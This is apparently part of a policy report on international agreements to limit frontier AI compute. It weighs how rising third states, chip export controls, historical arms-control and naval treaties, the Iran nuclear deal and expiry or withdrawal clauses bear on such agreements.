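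Powell's remedy for a shift in power, in which the rising state compensates the declining one, doesn't work well here because the state that gains is outside the agreement and owes the parties nothing. A and B are both declining, and would have to agree on what each would give C in return for its restraint.

China has more reason than the United States to worry about rising third states. Epoch AI estimates that countries other than these two together hold 18% of AI compute, compared with China's 10%. Many of those countries are American partners. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* also lists the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and India. If Chinese planners added every other country's compute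 to America's, the total would be nine times China's compute, up from seven times for America alone.

Washington may be encouraging them to count that way. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that warns governments they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with it. It is not publicly known whether the letter was sent. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members, and Kazakhstan has joined both that organization and Pax Silica.

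### What third states are building

No single third state has close to as much AI compute as the United States. If the earlier guesses about growth in 2026 are right, a freeze at the end of the year would hold the American stock at about 35 million H100-equivalents and the Chinese stock at about 3.2 million. Third states would reach the Chinese level much sooner than the American one.

Japan's plan is the easiest to compare with these figures. Noetra, a venture with 44 corporate and institutional investors, is developing models for robots and factories. It plans a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's new Rubin processors. On the generous assumption that each equals ten H100s, the cluster would have 275,000 H100-equivalents. If China and the United States froze their computing power, a state that started with only this cluster and doubled its own every ten months would match China in about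 three years and the United States in nearly six.

Europe's plans are larger and less certain. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private investment. The Commission has described each as having about 100,000 advanced chips, so seven would hold about 700,000, equivalent to several million H100s if the chips were recent enough. But the €30 billion total is only about 5% of what five American companies expect to spend in 2026, and Brookings complains that member states are still competing over who will host the sites.

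The Gulf states have money and cheap energy. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus could power about four million H100s, more than China's whole stock, at the 1.2 kilowatts per chip implied by Scher and Thiergart's example. Newer chips would do several times as much work with the same power. But only 200 megawatts were due in 2026, and American companies would operate much of the campus. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each.

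Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 processors to South Korea's government and companies. South Korea also has some skill at using processors to develop AI models. Its science ministry, citing Epoch AI's list of notable models, counted eight South Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. India has less publicly funded compute. Its government offered about 38,000 processors for subsidised hire in late 2025, though foreign cloud companies are building much larger sites there.

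*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that Europe and other "bridge powers" could probably produce frontier models within a few years by pooling their existing and planned compute, although they would have to invest much more to keep up as the frontier moves. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates how much talent these countries could mobilise, since many of the 87 probably work for American companies and earn American salaries.

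### How far they depend on American chips

Almost all of these plans rely on Nvidia chips, which is the best argument that the problem is manageable. The United States could slow a third state's growth by refusing export licences, and the third state could not easily replace the chips, since Huawei makes too few even for China. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies formed a coalition, no outside country could realistically make state-of-the-art AI chips, because a handful of companies control each step of production.

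In this calculation, refusing licences lengthens the third state's doubling time. If Washington could lengthen it from 10 months to 20, C would reach the cap in 66 months instead of 33. If Washington stopped sales completely, C would never reach the cap.

But Washington would have to restrict some of its own suppliers, including South Korea for memory, the Netherlands for lithography machines and Japan for materials and production equipment. Brookings recommends that none of these countries use its supplies as a threat, but if the American government cut off South Korea's data centres, it could hardly expect South Korean memory makers to keep supplying it as before. American companies would also lose their best remaining customers just as a freeze stopped them from selling at home.

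Third states also have a reason to escape control over their supply. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of its models. Because the company couldn't check nationalities in real time, it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Brookings suggests that middle powers buy strategic reserves of advanced chips together, support their own chipmakers and keep openly available models as a fallback. These measures would delay the effects of a later embargo, as Chinese companies' stockpiles of foreign memory chips did.

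Even a complete embargo leaves a country with the chips it already has. If 9% of C's 10,000 chips failed each year and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the time C needs for the forbidden run would fall from nearly eight years to 289 days in about 28 months. A could do the run in 289 days when the agreement was signed. MIRI accepts that better algorithms outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but thinks this would take a state with little compute many years. That is probably right if the coalition stops its own research, since the threefold rate comes from a period when the richest laboratories were all contributing.

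China would also notice that the United States controls the export restrictions. A deal in which the United States promised to restrain third states would require China to trust American export policy, which it already has good reason to doubt. If the United States relaxed the restrictions for its allies, China would fall behind them before the United States did, and the United States might have little objection.

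### Three nuclear treaties

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other's retaliation. From 1974, each could keep one site with up to 100 interceptors. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes his complaint that the treaty hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". Bush also argued that the Cold War had ended. The third states were mainly North Korea and Iran, and Bush was acting on a forecast, because neither could yet reach the American mainland with a missile. North Korea had fired a multi-stage rocket over Japan in 1998, but it didn't test an intercontinental missile until 2017.

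Critics thought the forecast was convenient, because many Republicans had wanted a national missile defence since the 1980s and disliked the treaty whatever North Korea did. The United States later deployed 44 interceptors, fewer than half the number the treaty allowed at its one permitted site. But the treaty also banned any defence of the whole country, and the permitted site would have been in North Dakota instead of Alaska. The Clinton administration had tried to amend the treaty, but Russia had refused. The threat was real, but it doesn't show that the United States had to withdraw.

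The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty harmed some states more than others. Russia relied on its missiles getting through American defenses, and the day after the withdrawal took effect it declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on its land-based missiles. When Vladimir Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons in 2018, he called them a response to the withdrawal. China, which had only about 20 missiles able to reach the United States in 2002, was not a party to the treaty and had no say.

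The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the closest match to the arithmetic above, because its cap was zero. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so a single such missile put any outside state over the limit. China built hundreds of them. Russia complained about this before the United States did, and in 2007 the two countries jointly invited the rest of the world to join the ban, without success. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China were a member.

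The United States gave a different official reason for leaving. In February 2019 it announced that Russia had broken the treaty by deploying the 9M729 missile, and the treaty ended that August. NATO governments supported the accusation. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. But Donald Trump had already complained in October 2018 that the treaty did not include China, and the day after it ended his defence secretary said he wanted to put missiles of the kind it had banned in Asia. In 2024 the US Army took a launcher that the treaty would have banned to the Philippines.

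Both explanations are probably true. The Russian violation gave Washington a legal case that its allies would accept, while China's missiles meant that restoring Russian compliance would no longer have solved the problem. A party that wants to leave because of a third state has an incentive to look hard for violations by its partner. In an AI agreement it might well find some, because it is difficult to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary work.

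New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Trump demanded China's inclusion during his first term, and Beijing refused. Biden extended the treaty for five years in 2021 without China. The terms allowed only one extension, so the limits would end in February 2026 unless the parties agreed to something new. Days before the limits expired, Trump said "We'll just do a better agreement" (Averre 2026, *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*), and he wanted China in it.

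China seems to have mattered more to the failure to replace the expired treaty than to its decline. Inspections had already stopped when Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, accusing the United States of breaking the terms. Moscow offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if Washington did the same, and says it got no answer, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. An American government worried only about Russia would have had a reason to accept, but one that also expected to face a much larger Chinese force had less reason to limit itself to 1,550 warheads.

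The American demand also led Russia to name third states of its own. The Kremlin says that any new talks must take account of British and French weapons, and France announced this year that it will enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that China has more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and wants the other two to make large cuts before it accepts limits. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) gives China's smaller arsenal as a main reason for its reluctance. A limit at present levels would make China's inferiority permanent, while equal limits would let it build far more warheads than it has now, which the other two would be unlikely to regard as arms control.

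The White House called for three-way talks with Russia and China in September, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026). When the three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no limits.

Nuclear arsenals grow slowly. The Pentagon has forecast that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which implies a doubling time of seven or eight years. At that rate China would need about a decade to go from 600 warheads to the cap of 1,550. A third state that started at the same share of an AI cap, about 39%, would reach the cap in 14 months if its chip stock doubled every ten months. Washington and Moscow had two presidencies to argue about China, but the parties to an AI agreement might have to settle how to deal with a rising third state before they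 had finished inspecting each other's data centres.

### What AI proposals do about outsiders

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent any third state from rising. Non-members could not own or operate AI chips without supervision if the chips might contribute to superintelligence, and members would help one another stop development elsewhere. The notes on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* favor stricter controls on chipmaking equipment than on chips, partly because a country might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member states, but the coalition could end that access too.

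MIRI also proposes giving members access to shared computing clusters, and giving poorer members technical help and a smaller share of the cost. Countries that stayed out would face bans on their AI services and, if they moved towards superintelligence, sanctions, cyberattacks and finally the seizure or destruction of their hardware. MIRI wants every country with a very large number of advanced chips to join early, and expects most of them to do so because they depend on trade with the United States or China.

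It also lists ways outsiders could damage the agreement without building anything dangerous. A member could secretly move its own research to an unmonitored country, where the other members would take longer to detect it. Researchers could emigrate, and companies outside the agreement could undercut those that pay for compliance. The draft treaty would ban members' citizens from assisting prohibited research anywhere, but it would be hard to enforce this against a researcher who had already left.

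Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. They consider one superintelligence built by an outsider comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so an AI agreement that only matched the treaty's record would fail.

A third state might also prefer to join later. The draft gives the United States and China vetoes on an executive council that they may expand, while other members accept the limits that the two set. A state whose stock doubles every ten months can expect to double its bargaining strength by waiting that long, provided the embargo doesn't slow its growth first. The founders would have to offer good terms early or penalize delay.

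Plan A lets other countries catch up. It begins with the United States and China and would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Kokotajlo told them that the plan aims to spread AI in this way so that a few companies or governments can't monopolise it, and that the spread would follow naturally from slower research and published methods. If all members are under a shared ceiling, it isn't necessarily dangerous for them to become more equal. However, published algorithms help countries that haven't yet joined as much as anyone else, so it matters a great deal when they join.

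Third countries would also help enforce the deal. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* quotes the scenario's arrangement for new data centres, which puts China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each owner would expect its rival to seize the site, so it would destroy its own chips first. Canada and Mongolia would receive money, jobs and a share of the new AI economy. They would also become obvious military targets, and they could ask for much more once the data centres were full.

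In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A treats Taiwan and other third parties as side issues when they are part of the core problem. He points out that the scenario goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement, with about 99% of global AI compute accounted for, in roughly three years. The objection is strongest for Taiwan, whose factories make most advanced AI chips and whose status Washington and Beijing dispute. Any clause about Taiwanese accession would force the two governments to define that status.

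Finke assumes that some states remain outside the agreement. In his scenario, China and the members of NATO have signed, and an outsider that was far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit. It starts building the facilities, and when these are ready it will be roughly level with the leading signatories. The fastest builders of large AI data centres have needed about four months, so the signatories have little time to raise their limit or leave. Finke bases his proposed notice period on this timescale. If all the capable states had signed, he would not include a right to withdraw.

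The scenario assumes a high limit, about what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. If the limit were the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations, the outsider would already be able to reach it. Japan's planned cluster could complete a run of that size in about two and a half hours, using the generous conversion above and assuming 40% utilisation. A ceiling that low can work only if nearly every owner of a large cluster joins at the start or gives up its chips.

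General treaty law might not let a signatory leave either. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking the signatories would probably qualify. But the article covers only changes that the parties did not foresee. Negotiators who had done the arithmetic would have foreseen this one, so the agreement itself would need a right to withdraw or an escalator clause that raises both caps when an outsider grows.

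## Naval limits and the Iran nuclear deal as earlier cases

States outside the nuclear treaties helped to undo them, but the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran broke down mainly because of their own members. The naval treaties fixed ratios between fleets, and the Iran deal aimed for a stated breakout time. In both cases governments knew years ahead when the balance would shift, so both can be used to test the idea that a party leaves an agreement because it expects to lose ground.

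### The naval ratio of 1922

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleships that strained their budgets. At a conference in Washington that November, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building for ten years, scrap the ships under construction and hold their fleets to a fixed ratio. The resulting treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), limited each country's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and similar large warships. The United States and the British Empire could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, which gave the three main navies a ratio of 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and a navy could normally replace an old one only after 20 years.

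Britain expected to come third if the naval race continued, so parity with the United States was better than any result it could get by building, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). The American and Japanese navies regarded each other as the most likely enemy. Japan's navy calculated that it needed at least 70% of the American fleet's strength to win a war in the western Pacific. American planners had reached much the same figure, so they wanted to hold Japan to 60%. The ten points mattered because Japanese planners assumed that a fleet crossing an ocean to attack had to be about 1.5 times as large as the defender's. The American fleet would be 1.67 times as large as Japan's at 60%, but only 1.43 times as large at 70%.

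Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, accepted the 60% ratio over his officers' protests. He thought Japan needed good relations with Washington and could not afford the race. He also won a clause that stopped the three powers from fortifying most of their Pacific islands further, so an American fleet would have to fight far from a modern base. This made the 60% ratio less dangerous for Japan than it looked. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, Hughes had an advantage in the bargaining because American code-breakers were reading Japanese cables.

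Another admiral, Kato Kanji, thought the ratio meant defeat and swore that "war with America starts today!" He spent the next decade building a faction in the navy that demanded 70%.

### The London treaty and the falling cruiser ratio

The Washington treaty set no overall limit on cruisers, destroyers or submarines, so the competition moved to those ships. The political scientist Hedley Bull later argued that the limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on aircraft carriers and submarines, as Ernest May recalls in his foreword to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994). A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on limits for the smaller ships. The three powers tried again in London in 1930, when the Depression had made savings urgent.

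Their compromise gave Japan 69.75% of American strength in these smaller ships overall, but only about 60% in heavy cruisers, the type both navies thought essential in a battle. To make this easier for Japan to accept, the United States agreed to finish its last three heavy cruisers slowly, one a year from 1936. Japan's allowance was fixed at 108,400 tons, so its ratio would fall on a known schedule as the American ships were completed.

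| End of year | American heavy cruisers, in tons | Japan's tonnage as a share of America's |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 150,000 | 72% |
| 1936 | 160,000 | 68% |
| 1937 | 170,000 | 64% |
| 1938 | 180,000 | 60% |

The treaty also provided for another conference in 1935, when Japan's position would be strongest. Both naval treaties could lapse at the end of 1936, the year the ratio would first drop below 70%.

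Under the bargaining model used earlier, though, the scheduled decline was far too small to justify a break. Japan's share of the two countries' combined heavy-cruiser tonnage would fall from 42% to 38% over three years, or about 1.5 points a year. With the earlier values (a discount factor of 0.9 and a yearly conflict cost of 0.1), a party starting at 42% prefers conflict only if it expects to lose about 7.6 points in one year. Tonnage is a crude measure of a navy's chance of winning, but the scheduled decline is well below that threshold.

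The fleets were about to change more than the treaty limits were. The United States had left much of its allowance unused in the 1920s, when President Calvin Coolidge stood by while Congress paid for only two of the eight cruisers it had authorised. In 1934 Congress voted to build up to treaty strength. TIME reported that the Senate bill would pay for an aircraft carrier, 65 destroyers and 30 submarines over seven years, at a cost of $750 million to $1 billion. Japan had grown used to a better ratio than the one it had signed, and the new American ships would end that advantage without breaking the treaty.

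### Why Japan left

Leaving the treaties could only make this worse, since they were the one limit on a much richer rival. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi had warned in 1930 that Japan could not win an arms race. He got the London treaty ratified with the Emperor's help, but its opponents claimed that signing it had violated the Emperor's supreme command of the armed forces, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. Six weeks after ratification a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who later died of the wound.

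Kato Kanji's faction then drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, used Japanese naval records to trace the opposition, which was strongest in the Naval General Staff, the body that planned for war. According to *Return to great power competition*, the navy lost control of the public debate after the London conference and the invasion of Manchuria in 1931, and began its own public campaign in mid-1933.

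By then Japan was demanding an end to the ratios, having earlier sought a better one. In November 1934 its ambassador in Washington, Saito Hiroshi, called for a "common upper limit for all navies", according to Papers Past's *No Ratios*. On 29 December, two days before the deadline, Saito delivered Japan's notice that it would end the Washington treaty. In the accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, he regretted that no other power would join Japan in giving notice and denied any plan for "naval aggrandisement". Two months earlier, the naval staff had asked for designs for what became the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the size the treaty allowed.

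Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, replied for the United States that nations had a right to equal security, but that this did not require equal fleets. Japan's delegates walked out of the next conference in January 1936, and the limits lapsed on 31 December 1936. Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker treaty that capped the size of ships but not of fleets.

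Shifting capacity explains why the navy's argument became more persuasive in 1934, but not why Japan chose an open race that was likely to speed up its decline. The political defeat of the treaty's supporters and the value both sides put on status explain that choice better. In the 1920s governments had also wanted to save money on warships, but by the mid-1930s shipbuilding was helping to revive their economies, so an agreement that prevented it was worth less to all of them.

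The theory fits 1941 better. After Congress voted for a huge fleet expansion in 1940, Japanese planners estimated that their navy would fall from roughly 70% of America's in 1941 to 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. By the tonnage measure, Japan would lose about ten points between 1943 and 1944 alone, more than the 8.5 at which the model predicts conflict. An American oil embargo added to the pressure, and Japan attacked in December 1941.

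### How the Iran deal set breakout at a year

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The deal limited a quantity that planners could calculate much more precisely. Iran then had about ten tonnes of low-enriched uranium and about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly 10,000 of them running. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate uranium-235, the form that bombs need. American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months, well short of the year the negotiators wanted.

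The calculation resembles the one for a training run:

breakout time = enrichment work needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × work each does in a year)

Separative work units measure the effort needed to enrich uranium. Producing weapon-grade uranium that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235 takes about 5,400 units, starting from natural uranium. Starting from slightly enriched uranium takes much less work, because most of the effort goes into the early stages. Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, does about 0.9 units a year.

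The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, which together do about 4,550 units of enrichment work a year. It also capped Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, enriched to no more than 3.67%. Using that stock first, Iran would need about 4,400 more units for a bomb, which would take nearly 12 months. The table shows what happens when one limit changes. It leaves out the time needed to install idle machines and to turn the uranium into a weapon.

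| Centrifuges | Low-enriched uranium | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 IR-1s | Stock held before the deal | 2 months |
| 5,060 IR-1s | Stock held before the deal | 4 months |
| 10,000 IR-1s | 300 kg | 6 months |
| 5,060 IR-1s | 300 kg | 12 months |
| 3,000 machines, each five times as productive | 300 kg | 4 months |
| 3,000 machines, each five times as productive | No limit | under 6 weeks |

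The Iran nuclear deal had to cap both centrifuges and uranium, because neither cap would have been enough alone. It also restricted work on advanced centrifuges, because better machines would have shortened breakout time even if their number stayed the same.

The deal limited Iran to 5,060 centrifuges for ten years from January 2016, and limited its uranium stock and enrichment for 15. Inspectors would monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and uranium mining for 25. A confidential document published by the Associated Press in 2016 showed that Iran planned to replace its old centrifuges with several thousand better ones from January 2027, which would cut breakout time to six months or less. President Barack Obama had said in April 2015 that breakout time might shrink almost to zero by years 13 to 15.

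### The expiry dates and the American withdrawal

Critics mainly attacked the deal's expiry dates. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told Congress in March 2015 that a deal whose limits expired in about a decade would pave Iran's way to the bomb. Supporters answered that without a deal Iran would have been two or three months from a bomb in 2015, that Iran would remain bound by its promise never to build one, and that a later government would have years of inspection data to help it respond to any breakout. Both sides were describing the same forecast, but critics compared 2030 with 2016, while supporters compared the deal with having no deal.

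When Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, he called its expiry provisions unacceptable and objected that it ignored Iran's missiles and support for armed groups abroad. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, and the ten-year centrifuge limit still had more than seven years to run.

In theory, one reason for leaving the deal so early was that Iran was then at its weakest, because it had shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and taken two-thirds of its centrifuges out of service. Washington could bring back sanctions at once, while Iran would need years to rebuild. But party politics probably mattered more than the dates. Britain, France and Germany had the same forecast and stayed in the deal. Trump had campaigned against it as his predecessor's mistake, and one president could undo it alone because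 Obama had not submitted it to the Senate as a treaty.

Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the withdrawal while pressing the Europeans to make up for lost trade. It then broke them in stages. It exceeded the 300-kilogram stockpile limit in July 2019, began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and reached 60% that April. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official, Colin Kahl, put breakout time at about 12 days. The United States had left partly because breakout time would shrink around 2030, but it shrank almost a decade before then.

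### Since 2025

In June 2025 the governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Iran stopped inspectors from checking the bombed sites. Britain, France and Germany restored United Nations sanctions from 28 September using the deal's own procedure, and in October Iran announced that the deal had expired and no longer bound it, as Radio Svoboda reported. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in late February 2026, and the heavy fighting wound down in April.

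The attacks destroyed many centrifuges but ended the inspections that had shown other governments what Iran had left. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the agency said in its report of 13 November 2026 that it could not verify the location of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to near bomb grade, or of about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched material. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, i24NEWS reported.

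The missing uranium matters more than the missing centrifuges. Uranium at 60% has already had about 99% of the enrichment work needed for weapon-grade material, so producing enough for one bomb would take only about 60 more units of work. A single group of 174 advanced centrifuges could do that in a month in a small, uninspected building. Breakout time may be longer than before the strikes if Iran has few working machines, but nobody outside Iran can calculate it, and there is no upper limit on how long detection could take.

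Talks have not yet returned to numerical limits. On 15 November an Iranian spokesman said enrichment limits were not under discussion with Washington (*Baghaei*, 2026, from the Azerbaijani agency Report). Five days later, The Times of Israel's *Iran's FM sets red line on enriched uranium* (2026) reported that the foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, refused to let the uranium leave the country and wanted guarantees that the United States was serious. In 2015 Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief that lasted little more than two years, so it has reason to ask for more this time.

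### Four questions for both cases

| | Naval treaties | Iran deal |
|---|---|---|
| Was the shift foreseen? | Yes, the 1930 treaty scheduled it and Congress voted openly for the rest | Yes, almost to the year |
| Who expected to lose ground? | Japan | The United States and its allies, whose margin would shrink |
| Did the terms provide for it? | Only through conferences, where changes needed everyone's consent | Sanctions could return until October 2025, but nothing could extend the limits |
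| What ended the agreement? | Japan's lawful notice | The American withdrawal, then Iran's breaches |

In both cases the party that expected to decline left the agreement, as the theory predicts. But others with the same forecast chose to stay, including Hamaguchi in Tokyo and three European governments. The coming shift gave opponents of each agreement an argument, and domestic politics decided whether they won. Two cases can't show how often parties that expect to decline leave, and agreements that survived a shift would be less likely to attract attention.

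Both agreements ended when a country openly withdrew, not because someone secretly built a forbidden weapon, so better detection would not have saved either one. Japan had exceeded some tonnage limits, but it followed the naval treaty's procedure for leaving. The United States announced its withdrawal from the Iran deal on television.

### What carries over to AI

The Iran deal's limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium have a rough equivalent in AI. Chips are like centrifuges, and trained models are like enriched uranium because much of the work needed to reach the forbidden level is already done. An AI agreement that capped chips but let its parties keep models close to that level would resemble the second row of the enrichment table, where Iran has few centrifuges but a large stock. Shipping the stock to Russia, as Iran did, would not work for models because their owners could keep copies.

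The naval treaties also suggest trouble for any agreement that freezes the present balance. Japan's navy would not accept 60% of the American fleet, although the alternative was worse. A freeze at the end of 2026 would hold China to about 9% of American AI compute. Even if this limit suited Beijing until 2029, a Chinese official who defended it at home would be in a weaker position than Hamaguchi was. Equal caps would be easier for Beijing to accept but much harder for Washington.

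Bull's point about carriers and submarines also applies to AI. A cap on chips gives every laboratory a stronger reason to look for better algorithms, just as the cap on battleships made carriers more attractive. The 5:5:3 ratio still limited battleships after carriers had begun to matter more, and a chip cap could likewise lose its value even if every party complied.

The biggest difference between these cases and AI is the speed of change. Under the Washington treaty, a navy could lay down a replacement ship three years before the old one was due to retire. That was roughly how long a ship took to build, and build times hardly changed while the treaty lasted. Iran's IR-1 centrifuge derives from a European design of the 1970s, and the replacements Iran planned for 2027 were at most about five times as productive. If AI algorithms improve threefold a year, they improve fivefold in about 18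 months. Iran would also have had to install its new centrifuges where inspectors could count them, whereas a developer can adopt a better algorithm without any visible installation.

In the worked example, state B's margin disappears after 17 months, which leaves much less time for politics. By comparison, twelve years passed between the Washington treaty and Japan's notice, and the United States left the Iran deal after less than two and a half years, when breakout time was still about 12 months. A two-year notice period like the Washington treaty's would last longer than the protection it was meant to wind down.

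## Expiry, review and withdrawal clauses

The parties to the naval treaties could change the terms only by unanimous consent, and the Iran deal had no clause for extending its limits. A party that expected to lose ground could accept the loss or leave. An AI agreement could give such a party other options, and treaty practice offers seven tools for this. Six would be clauses in the text. The seventh, the doctrine of changed circumstances, is part of general treaty law and applies even if the text doesn't mention it.

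| Clause | What triggers it | Shift it handles | How a party can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed duration | A date on which the whole agreement ends | Any shift, because the parties bargain afresh | Prepare to race, then refuse to renew |
| Scheduled review | A date on which the parties reconsider the terms | Shocks that could favour either side | Demand better terms after growing stronger |
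| Sunset clause | A date on which one limit ends | A limit that will become useless or unnecessary | Build up whatever the ended limit restricted, while the other limits still bind the rival |
| Indexed cap | A change in a measured quantity | Better algorithms or chips | Hide progress or dispute the measurement |
| Escalator clause | An outsider builds beyond a stated level | A rising third state | Help an ally build past that level |
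| Withdrawal with notice | A party's own decision | Any shift | Threaten to leave in order to win concessions |
| Changed circumstances (Article 62) | A fundamental change that the parties did not foresee | A sudden and unexpected shift | Claim that a predictable shift was a surprise |

### Why states sign agreements that expire

Most international agreements don't bind states for ever, though a permanent commitment might show that they are serious. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, studies a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations treaty collection, dating from 1925 to 2004, and reports that the typical agreement has a finite duration. More than 80% of the economic agreements end on a set date, as do just over half of the environmental ones.

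Koremenos, a political scientist, explains the use of end dates mainly by uncertainty. States may refuse to commit if they think events could wipe out their expected gains, and an end date insures them against this. Koremenos argued in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) that states use finite terms more when the future is harder to predict and when they are more averse to risk, and less when finite terms are more burdensome. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing laws and institutions also influence how long an agreement lasts. AI has almost no such institutions yet.

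*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) describes a case in which a declining party accepted an expiry date. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to keep prices up. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing quickly, wanted room to expand. A short agreement suited them all, because each gained from keeping to it and could bargain again when it expired. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

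Brazil's share fell by about 0.4 points a year. In the bargaining model used earlier, it would take a one-year fall twenty times as large to make a party with that share prefer conflict. Brazil also had little to gain from leaving early, since a price war would not have stopped African farmers from planting coffee. Leaving an AI agreement early could be worth much more, because the winner of an AI race might be able to stop its rivals from ever catching up.

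A short agreement is also easier to negotiate, although it is harder to enforce. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, treats cooperation as two problems. States first bargain over which deal to adopt and then have to stop one another from cheating on it. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, the threat of retaliation deters cheating better, but favourable terms are also worth more, so each state has a stronger reason to hold out for them.

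Suppose that each side loses a tenth of the yearly prize if it goes a year without an agreement, and that one state could win an extra 1% of the prize in each year of the agreement by holding out for a year. If the agreement is permanent and the state has a discount factor of 0.9, the extra share is worth 9% of a year's prize, slightly less than the loss from delay. For a more patient state, with a discount factor of 0.98, it is worth 49%, nearly five times the loss. If the agreement lasts only five years, the extra share is worth less than 5% even to the patient state, so signing is better. In practice the old terms are often the starting point for the next negotiation, so holding out for a better five-year agreement would be worth somewhat more than this.

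Enforcement gets harder as the end date approaches. A party that cheats in the last month loses only a month of cooperation if its rival finds out. Inspectors would therefore have to be most alert near the end, when governments would have the least reason to keep paying them.

### Fixed terms and sunsets

Finke surveys the exit terms of earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. These terms mainly regulate how one state may leave. None specifies conditions that would show the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end.

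Finke recommends a five-year limit on training runs. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on these conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke takes the idea of settling the details later from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members mainly to research. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned, Finke wants the limits in force from the start and postpones only the conditions for relaxing them.

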